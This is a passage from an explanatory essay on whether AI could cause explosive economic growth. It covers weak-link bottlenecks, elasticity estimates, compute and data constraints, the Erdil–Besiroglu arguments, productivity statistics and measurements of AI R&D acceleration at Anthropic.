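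If only 3% of tasks cannot be automated, the loop almost exactly follows the explosive path towards a singularity for the first three and a half years, until the software is a thousand times better. Progress then slows. The next thousandfold improvement takes another 39 months, by the end of which the growth rate has fallen back to its initial level. If 20% of tasks cannot be automated, progress hardly accelerates.

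The value of θ matters as much as the share of tasks. With 3% of tasks left to people, the peak comes after roughly a 140-fold improvement if θ is 0.3. If θ is 0.9, it comes after a quadrillionfold improvement, far more than the trillionfold that Forethought estimates is possible for software. So if some task always needs people, any θ below 1 rules out a singularity, but if θ is only slightly below 1, physical limits would stop the growth long before the bottleneck did. These figures assume an r of 2, which is generous for software.

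### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti make the most thorough attempt to measure these bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". They combine their AI-generated task lists with US data on output, labour and capital for the whole private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks on which human labour is most expensive. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

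They set θ to 0.3 rather than estimating it from these data, and defend the choice with studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One survey of that literature arrives at 0.3, and two more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper bounds for θ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. These studies measure both effects together, while θ covers only the first.

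Machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the private business sector, and 4.2% in computer manufacturing. At θ = 0.3, a rate of 1.7% is enough to keep up with AI labour that grows by about 2.4% a year relative to human labour. AI labour is now growing far faster than that, so if θ is this low, automation must become many times faster than it has been since 1950 to keep up.

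Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving at their historical pace. They calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened, so most of the growth came from using machines on more tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%, because the machines would have been getting better at tasks that no longer limited output.

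This result is uncertain because it depends heavily on θ and even more on the measured automation rate. If θ is 0.1, the lost growth is 57%, and if it is 0.5, the lost growth is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate is half the language model's estimate, the gap between machine and human improvement in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". The gap was five points or more in an earlier abstract of the paper and is three or more in the March 2026 version.

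### Infinite productivity on part of the work

The formula also shows how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1−s))^(θ/(1−θ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Infinite productivity at everything software does would raise output by 2% if θ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if θ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then use half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, as a stand-in for everything a person could do remotely at a computer. Infinite productivity at all of that work would raise output by just under 20% if θ is 0.3 and by 50% if θ is 0.5. If θ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

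In a similar example from the published version of Jones's essay, AI that replaces cognitive labour making up half of economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives that figure if θ is 0.2.

These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the inputs to all other tasks unchanged, so everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. Suppose instead that the displaced third of the economy's inputs, all of it labour, moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there. The gain at θ = 0.3 would then be about 48% instead of 19%. Some displaced workers would be less good at the new tasks, so the actual gain is probably between these two figures. Both figures are one-time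 gains, and neither includes the effect of infinitely productive software engineers on the next round of research.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti build a model in which new ideas improve machines on every task, so firms automate more tasks. Part of output funds research. They set r to a third, close to the estimate for the whole US economy, and assume that people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks they still do. They then run the model with two sets of numbers.

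In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2% a year. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

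The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, because the model assumes that computer-like progress had already reached the whole economy by then. If that happens later, the dates in the fast case should move later too.

The model also has its own measure of loop strength, with 1 as the threshold. It is 0.95 in the historical case and 2.06 in the fast one. With the human population growing by 1% a year, a strength of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, so the supposedly ordinary future leads in the end to an extraordinary economy. The approach is just very slow, as it was in the earlier examples near the threshold. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that shows where these numbers come from:

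loop strength ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−θ)) ÷ growth rate of output

For private business that is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) ÷ 3, or roughly 1. With the other values held constant, a θ of 0.5 raises it to 1.3, and halving the automation rate lowers it to below 0.6. Both changes are within the uncertainty of the inputs, so we can't tell from the data whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. The finding that the acceleration is slow is more robust.

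The simulations are still changing. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries in the February 2026 version. The income gain by 2060 in the historical case was 19% in Jones's February slides, 13% in the March paper and 15% in his May slides. In the fast case, the simulated growth rate for 2040 rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in May.

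### The dispute over the last tasks

Jones (2026) concludes more broadly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the May slides, Jones adds the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known 2005 race for such cars.

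Jones also thinks weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, even as they delay the benefits. Building something valuable requires every link to hold, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering adds little to GDP by the arithmetic above, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the assumed speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the figure in Jones's fast case. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some kinds of work for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and argues that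 θ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

Within the model, that last point is correct about human labour, because effective labour is just AI labour if f reaches 100%. But θ still determines how the economy combines machine work with whatever else is scarce, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next limits. The evidence for 2030 is also mostly about work at a computer, such as METR's finding that AI completes longer and longer tasks, and applying it to physical work is an extrapolation. On the other hand, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain practically nothing about AI agents.

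Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead to the model's structure, in which a single stock of ideas improves machines on all tasks at once. In reality, a task that slows everything else down becomes expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to aim their research at it. This would help to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition, since the incentive to automate the remaining tasks grows as they become fewer. But incentives don't guarantee success. Firms have had good reason to automate nursing and building work for decades, and people still do most of it.

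Coey also points out that AI research has no loop of its own in Jones and Tonetti's model. Ideas raise output, output pays for research, and research adds to one general pool. The model therefore applies an r of a third to everything, including chips and software, where estimates of r are several times higher. This is probably its most serious omission for the question of explosive growth, because the software and chip loops account for most of the loop strength in the four-sector model. The four-sector thresholds, however, don't account for weak links, which Jones and Tonetti's model includes.

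*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) goes further and says the standard forecast of slow growth is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen, which would make it a claim about technology rather than economics. This is only partly fair, because Jones and Tonetti do simulate full automation, and growth still takes decades to explode because machines take over the last tasks slowly. But how quickly machines take over those tasks is a technological question, and seventy years of data on earlier technologies, such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets, may be a poor guide to the answer.

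### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI did all the work of researchers, computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck. The earlier correction to the returns to research assumed a θ of 1 between researchers and experiments. The next table shows how much total research effort rises for other values of θ if hardware is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| θ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Ceiling |
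|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7 | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this θ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response gives θ. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies use about 26% more of it per employee, θ is 2.6.

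The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A software loop could then accelerate without more chips whenever r is above 1.

But the baseline treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest current models, each useful experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. In this version, the estimate of θ is −0.10. A negative θ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A θ of zero would mean that more researchers don't help without more experiments, and vice versa, so a software-only explosion couldn't happen unless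 ideas got easier to find.

Both results come from the same facts. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on people. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and when companies spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper, they must be using it to replace something else. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the experiments grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halves while the largest models grow tenfold, for example, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, companies spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, so they evidently found it hard to do without.

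Better algorithms don't obviously help in the second version. Forethought expects them to allow more experiments on the same chips, but a company will also use them to train a stronger frontier model, so a near-frontier experiment will still take the same fraction of the company's chips. Learning more from small experiments would help. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to extrapolate from small runs to large ones stays constant, but AI could ease the bottleneck if it were much better at this than people.

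Each estimate has a serious weakness. If the baseline were correctly specified, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but θ fell from 2.58 to below zero. One variant that calculates the price of computing differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the estimates in that check as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the baseline's 2.58, although the statistical uncertainty doesn't exclude 1. As the table shows, a value of 0.89 would rule out a singularity but still allow a very large acceleration.

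The second version depends on data that barely exist. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, even though that number is the input whose effect they want to estimate. They say the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

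The two results therefore leave θ for AI research almost unconstrained. A better test would deliberately vary the inputs, for example by giving comparable research teams different amounts of computing power. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to estimate θ, and AI companies could run such experiments most easily.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

Whether experiments must be large depends on what there is to discover. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model at many sizes and compared how much computing power each needed. Their most important comparison is between the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the LSTM, an older type of network that it replaced.

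The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a considerably better level. Other changes saved roughly the same percentage of computing power at every size. These included a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and a set of later refinements to the transformer.

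If most of the remaining discoveries are like the transformer, fixed hardware limits a software loop in two ways. Researchers would undervalue new ideas in small tests, and the ideas would stop gaining value because the models could no longer grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version would then be more realistic. If the discoveries are more like the optimiser, small experiments are enough.

However, the transformer isn't a clear example of a discovery that needed frontier hardware. A laboratory restricted to small models would still have seen a nearly eightfold saving, more than enough reason to try the idea at a larger size, though it couldn't have seen how much more there was to gain. We can't tell from the history of one architecture how many good ideas bring no saving in small tests, because researchers would have discarded those ideas without anyone noticing.

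### Data

Training data could be a bottleneck in the same way. If AI companies run short of good text, code or recordings, better algorithms and more chips might add little to what a model can do. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the inputs that could weaken the loop, but they also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that models can learn as much from less data. If software that is twice as good needs only half the data to learn the same thing, the usable supply of data doubles along with the software, and data never becomes the scarce input. The economic loop could also help, since companies with rising revenue can pay for more data. More data would be easier to get for programming problems, which a computer can generate and check, than for laboratory work or robotics, where data accumulate only as fast as the physical work is done.

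## Whether faster AI progress becomes faster economic growth

If data from physical work stay scarce, AI may get much better at improving its own software while its other abilities improve slowly. Most of the models so far leave out this possibility because they use one measure of AI quality to determine both how much research AI does and how much it adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two and find that AI progress can keep accelerating while economic growth does not.

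### Narrow and broad capabilities

Capabilities that help AI improve algorithms are called "narrow", and those that raise economic output are called "broad". An AI system that finds a cheaper way to train models helps to build its successor even if it can't look after a patient or repair a roof. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research, so only they appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress.

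Whether the acceleration carries over to the economy depends on the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the passthrough is constant, broad capabilities accelerate along with algorithmic progress. If it falls as algorithms improve, the acceleration carries over only when algorithmic progress speeds up by more than the passthrough falls.

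Suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.2, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%. Growth in broad capabilities then speeds up only if each doubling lowers the passthrough by less than about 13%. If the passthrough falls by 10% per doubling, growth in broad capabilities speeds up by about 3% per doubling. If it falls by 20%, that growth slows by about 8% per doubling, even though the algorithms are heading for a singularity. A falling passthrough also limits the total gain. If it starts at 1 and falls by 10% per doubling, broad capabilities can improve only about 700-fold, however efficient the algorithms become.

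The passthrough could fall if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms long before it has enough data to match them at other practical work. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Trammell and Korinek add that some of the information that research needs may come only from economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job. Even a large number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would then have to wait for the economy to produce that information.

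Narrow and broad acceleration overlap. Results in mathematics and much of programming are as easy to check as improvements to algorithms, so a narrow acceleration would probably include them and have some economic value. It could also spread if an AI system trying to raise its benchmark score discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data holding back its broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

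### Growth spurts

Even a narrow acceleration may be a growth spurt that fades because AI speeds up only one part of model training. Suppose training has two necessary steps, which use 90 and 10 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the 90-unit step. Research on that step follows the earlier software loop, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Improvement in the step AI works on | Computing power for both steps | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency, relative to the start | The same, if AI improved both steps |
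|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 90 + 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-fold | 30 + 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 9-fold | 10 + 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 90-fold | 1 + 10 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Growth accelerates until training is 2.5 times as efficient, then slows because the step AI isn't improving makes up a growing share of the cost. Overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold unless AI starts improving that step too.

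A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its natural limit. For example, if the programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double the speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently. Testing a new model architecture takes much more. Rapid gains in the easily checked work are therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole will keep accelerating.

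### GDP or one company's revenue

The economic loop, in which output pays for more computing power, can operate across a whole economy or within a single company. Across the economy, AI raises GDP, and part of the extra GDP pays for chips. Within a company, a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The company's loop doesn't require GDP to rise, because customers can pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages or other software.

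The company loop is already visible in AI companies' revenue, which has roughly tripled each year and has grown much faster at some companies. But investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so the loop's current strength depends largely on how much a better model raises investors' expectations. Those expectations can change much faster than revenue.

A company can expand this way as long as it is small compared with the economy. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024, or less than 2% of GDP. If that spending doubled every year while GDP grew by 2%, it would reach half of GDP after five years. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI had raised that rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as running out of GDP. Computing power could still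 grow faster than spending as chips improve, but more slowly than it does now.

Electricity and politics could limit investment sooner. Local opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have dropped $85 billion worth of projects over three years. If the acceleration needs more hardware, it will eventually also need models with broad capabilities, because customers outside AI research will have to find the models useful enough to pay for that hardware.

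### Three arguments for explosive output growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether world output would grow by more than 30% in a year if AI could replace people in most or all of the economy. They give three arguments that growth could be that fast.

One argument is based on increasing returns. An economy with twice as many workers, machines and buildings can produce roughly twice as much. If AI systems are the workers, higher output can pay for more of all these inputs. The larger workforce also does more research, so doubling the inputs eventually more than doubles output. At the US economy's estimated r of 0.32, growth accelerates even if doubling the inputs raises output by only a little over 60% before technology improves.

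Another argument is that once AI can replace workers, growth could speed up without any further new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to calculate that an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its output could then build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But if a worker's job took ten times as much computation, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chips would take about eight years to become ten times cheaper at the rate of price decline Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Their calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that chips lose value slowly. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%.

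The remaining argument relies on a one-time gain. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, everyone moves to the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution θ is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold. If this rise takes less than about 17 years, growth averages more than 30% a year over that period, even if it later returns to its old rate.

Jones and Tonetti find more modest gains from infinitely productive AI, mainly because AI takes over a smaller share of work in their analysis. If AI does a third of tasks instead of 90%, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a gain of only 2.25 times. For a hundredfold gain, AI has to do much more than work at a computer.

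### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance of preventing explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions must hold worldwide for decades |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could still grow about a hundredfold |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
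| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | Gains are large even if people keep some tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% | These services are a small part of the economy |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output without new ideas |
| Earlier technologies didn't accelerate growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
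| Physical limits stop growth | 1–10% | The limits are still far away |

Regulation has become more plausible because training advanced AI takes large, conspicuous amounts of computing power. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expect better algorithms and cheaper chips to reduce the amount needed, so enforcement would require increasing surveillance. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smuggling made the bans largely ineffective. This precedent shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. Restricting its use at home is a different task, which governments have managed with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more like nuclear weapons, because countries would fear falling behind.

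Shortages of land and energy don't seem close. Towns and cities cover about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If their share stays at 5%, technology improves by 1% a year, and the population is constant, replacing labour with machines raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. If other inputs can't easily replace natural resources, the resources' share of income will rise as they become scarce and growth will eventually slow, but probably only after a long acceleration.

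Automation could be slow because some tasks need far more computing power or data than others. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year, compared with 30% if the same rise took 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI first has a noticeable effect on the economy, so even their slowest plausible case is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would also be faster than average towards the end, when AI removes the last bottlenecks. In their calculations, delays of a few years in building up the stock of AI workers only slightly reduce the growth rate.

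People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and they may continue to prefer human teachers and therapists. If such preferences apply to 5–10% of today's tasks and θ is 0.7, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, output can still rise more than a thousandfold. Under their pessimistic assumptions, with 25% of tasks and a θ of one third, output rises only eightfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if this happens within eight years. The low probability they give this objection therefore depends on people preferring human workers for only a small share of tasks.

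Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as 33–66%, if AI becomes able to do nearly all tasks. Although each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, the chance that none of them does would be between 9% and 57% if they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If AI proves very good at solving problems, for example, it will help to overcome several bottlenecks at once.

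### What has changed since 2023

Much of the debate has moved from the effects of full automation to what happens before it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists work on how wages could change during the transition, on bottlenecks, and on the conditions for an explosion when AI automates its own research. It calls those conditions demanding. Erdil and Besiroglu's main arguments assume that AI has already replaced most labour, so they don't show whether automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth.

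According to Trammell and Korinek, output growth speeds up under almost any standard assumptions if machines replace people in production, but the long-run effect may be small if machines replace people only in research. For example, with r at one third and a population that grows by 1% a year, automating only research raises long-run growth in technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

Growth could be much faster for a while because the research workforce would suddenly expand. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months. The virtual researchers might also invent machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, which would make the acceleration last.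 It is also possible that r is higher for AI than for human research, in which case automating research might be enough on its own.

Explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense may not need a self-improving loop. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), full automation could raise output growth to nearly the growth rate of computing power, which has historically been 20–30% a year.

### Would people stop saving?

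Fast growth requires a lot of investment, but people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. If they spent most of their income instead, the economy could no longer build machines quickly enough to keep accelerating.

Trammell and Korinek reply that the same growth would make saving much more rewarding. In the standard model of saving, people plan their spending so that

growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) ÷ η

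Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η (eta) measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. If impatience is 1% and η is 2, an interest rate of 5% leads people to plan for their consumption to grow 2% a year. At an interest rate of 41%, they plan for 20% growth a year, which is possible only if they invest enough now.

The share of income that people save may still fall, but Trammell and Korinek show that if η is constant, this share can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. For consumption growth to stay at 2% in the example, η would have to rise from 2 to 20, and then keep rising as returns increased. The objection therefore works only if people become so satisfied as they get richer that they won't postpone consumption even for enormous returns.

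The effect also depends on who receives the income. People who live mainly on income from capital currently save more than people who live mainly on wages, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. But saving could fall if retirees own most of the capital and spend their wealth. Lower saving would delay the acceleration even if it didn't prevent it.

### What the statistics show

US output per hour worked, excluding farming, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020, but quarterly figures are unreliable. The preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

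Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, so it looks more like a recovery than a new growth regime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't attribute the improvement to AI, and the recent period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

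Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Trammell and Korinek's models, this share falls when machines replace people in production, but a low share can have many other causes. They reviewed data up to 2025 and found no rise in the growth rate and no surge in information technology's share of capital. They attribute the modest increases in capital's share of output to causes other than AI.

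Businesses report little effect from AI so far. In a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

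GDP misses some of the benefits of AI. Cunningham and colleagues also cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the amounts imply benefits well above AI companies' revenue. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have raised measured US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

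Even if AI had caused the whole improvement in productivity growth since 2019, it would have added only 0.8 percentage points a year. This is evidence against an explosion already under way in the wider economy. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI progress could accelerate sharply inside AI companies before it affected the economy's output. Cunningham and colleagues call for data linking firms' output to their use of AI on particular tasks, to measure how much of each improvement in AI reaches the economy.

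## What measurements inside AI companies show

Any acceleration is likely to show first inside the companies that build the models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough first estimate that the feedback loop there was too weak for acceleration to sustain itself, but probably getting stronger. Two months later, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

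### The 15% threshold

The estimate multiplies three elasticities:

loop strength = (returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to software efficiency)

The first is r, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1. For the third they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Tripling a model's training compute has added about 7 points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency adds the same. One more point therefore takes about 15% better software. (This and the other percentages per point are continuous growth rates.)

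Suppose one extra point raises research effort by 15%. With an r of 1, the extra effort eventually makes software 15% more efficient, which adds another point. If each point raises effort by more than 15%, it leads to more than one further point, and the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, the upgrade would have had to make the company's research 15% more productive.

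Cunningham and colleagues lacked direct evidence on the middle elasticity, so they estimated it from engineers' own reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

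That is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making it four times as fast doesn't quadruple research effort. And the two numbers don't quite match, because the engineers were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the latest of the 16 points may also have helped more than the earlier ones. The table shows variations on the calculation.

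| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold speed-up, taken at face value | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold speed-up | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold speed-up of staff, with a third of the weight in research | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold speed-up, of which only the first 1.5-fold came in the first eight points | 12% in the last eight | 0.80 |
| Fourfold speed-up at face value, with r = 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |

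The last row uses the highest of the earlier estimates of r for frontier AI, which puts the loop above the threshold even though the models are no more useful. So the conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining depends on r as much as on the engineers' reports. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

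### How much faster staff say they work

Reported speed-ups have risen quickly. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. In April, Anthropic's engineers reported a speed-up of about 4 times, and by the autumn the company's staff were informally reporting about 12 times.

Questions about speed-up are hard to answer well, partly because "speed-up" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition. AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be just as happy with no AI but with technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a speed-up very unlikely. An engineer who finishes one coding task in a quarter of the time could honestly report "four times" and still fall far short of this standard.

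In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and added that people had given poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys before.

Measuring output avoids relying on opinions, but it can overstate how much faster research has become. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer from this how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI can neither speed up nor replace that work, their output of useful code can at most double, even if writing it takes no time. So an eightfold rise means either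 that AI also helps with the other work or that much of the new code is worth less than the old, perhaps because teams can test more ideas but don't have more good ones.

Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, by comparing its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is some evidence that AI now helps with judgement as well, though the comparison doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

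### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from the models' progress rather than the staff's impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

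The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress has been "around twice" as fast for well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

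The result depends a lot on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The apparent acceleration also depends on which models and which index are used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and the same pace of progress before and after it. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than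 Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index measures the narrow capabilities that matter for the feedback loop and may overstate progress in other areas.

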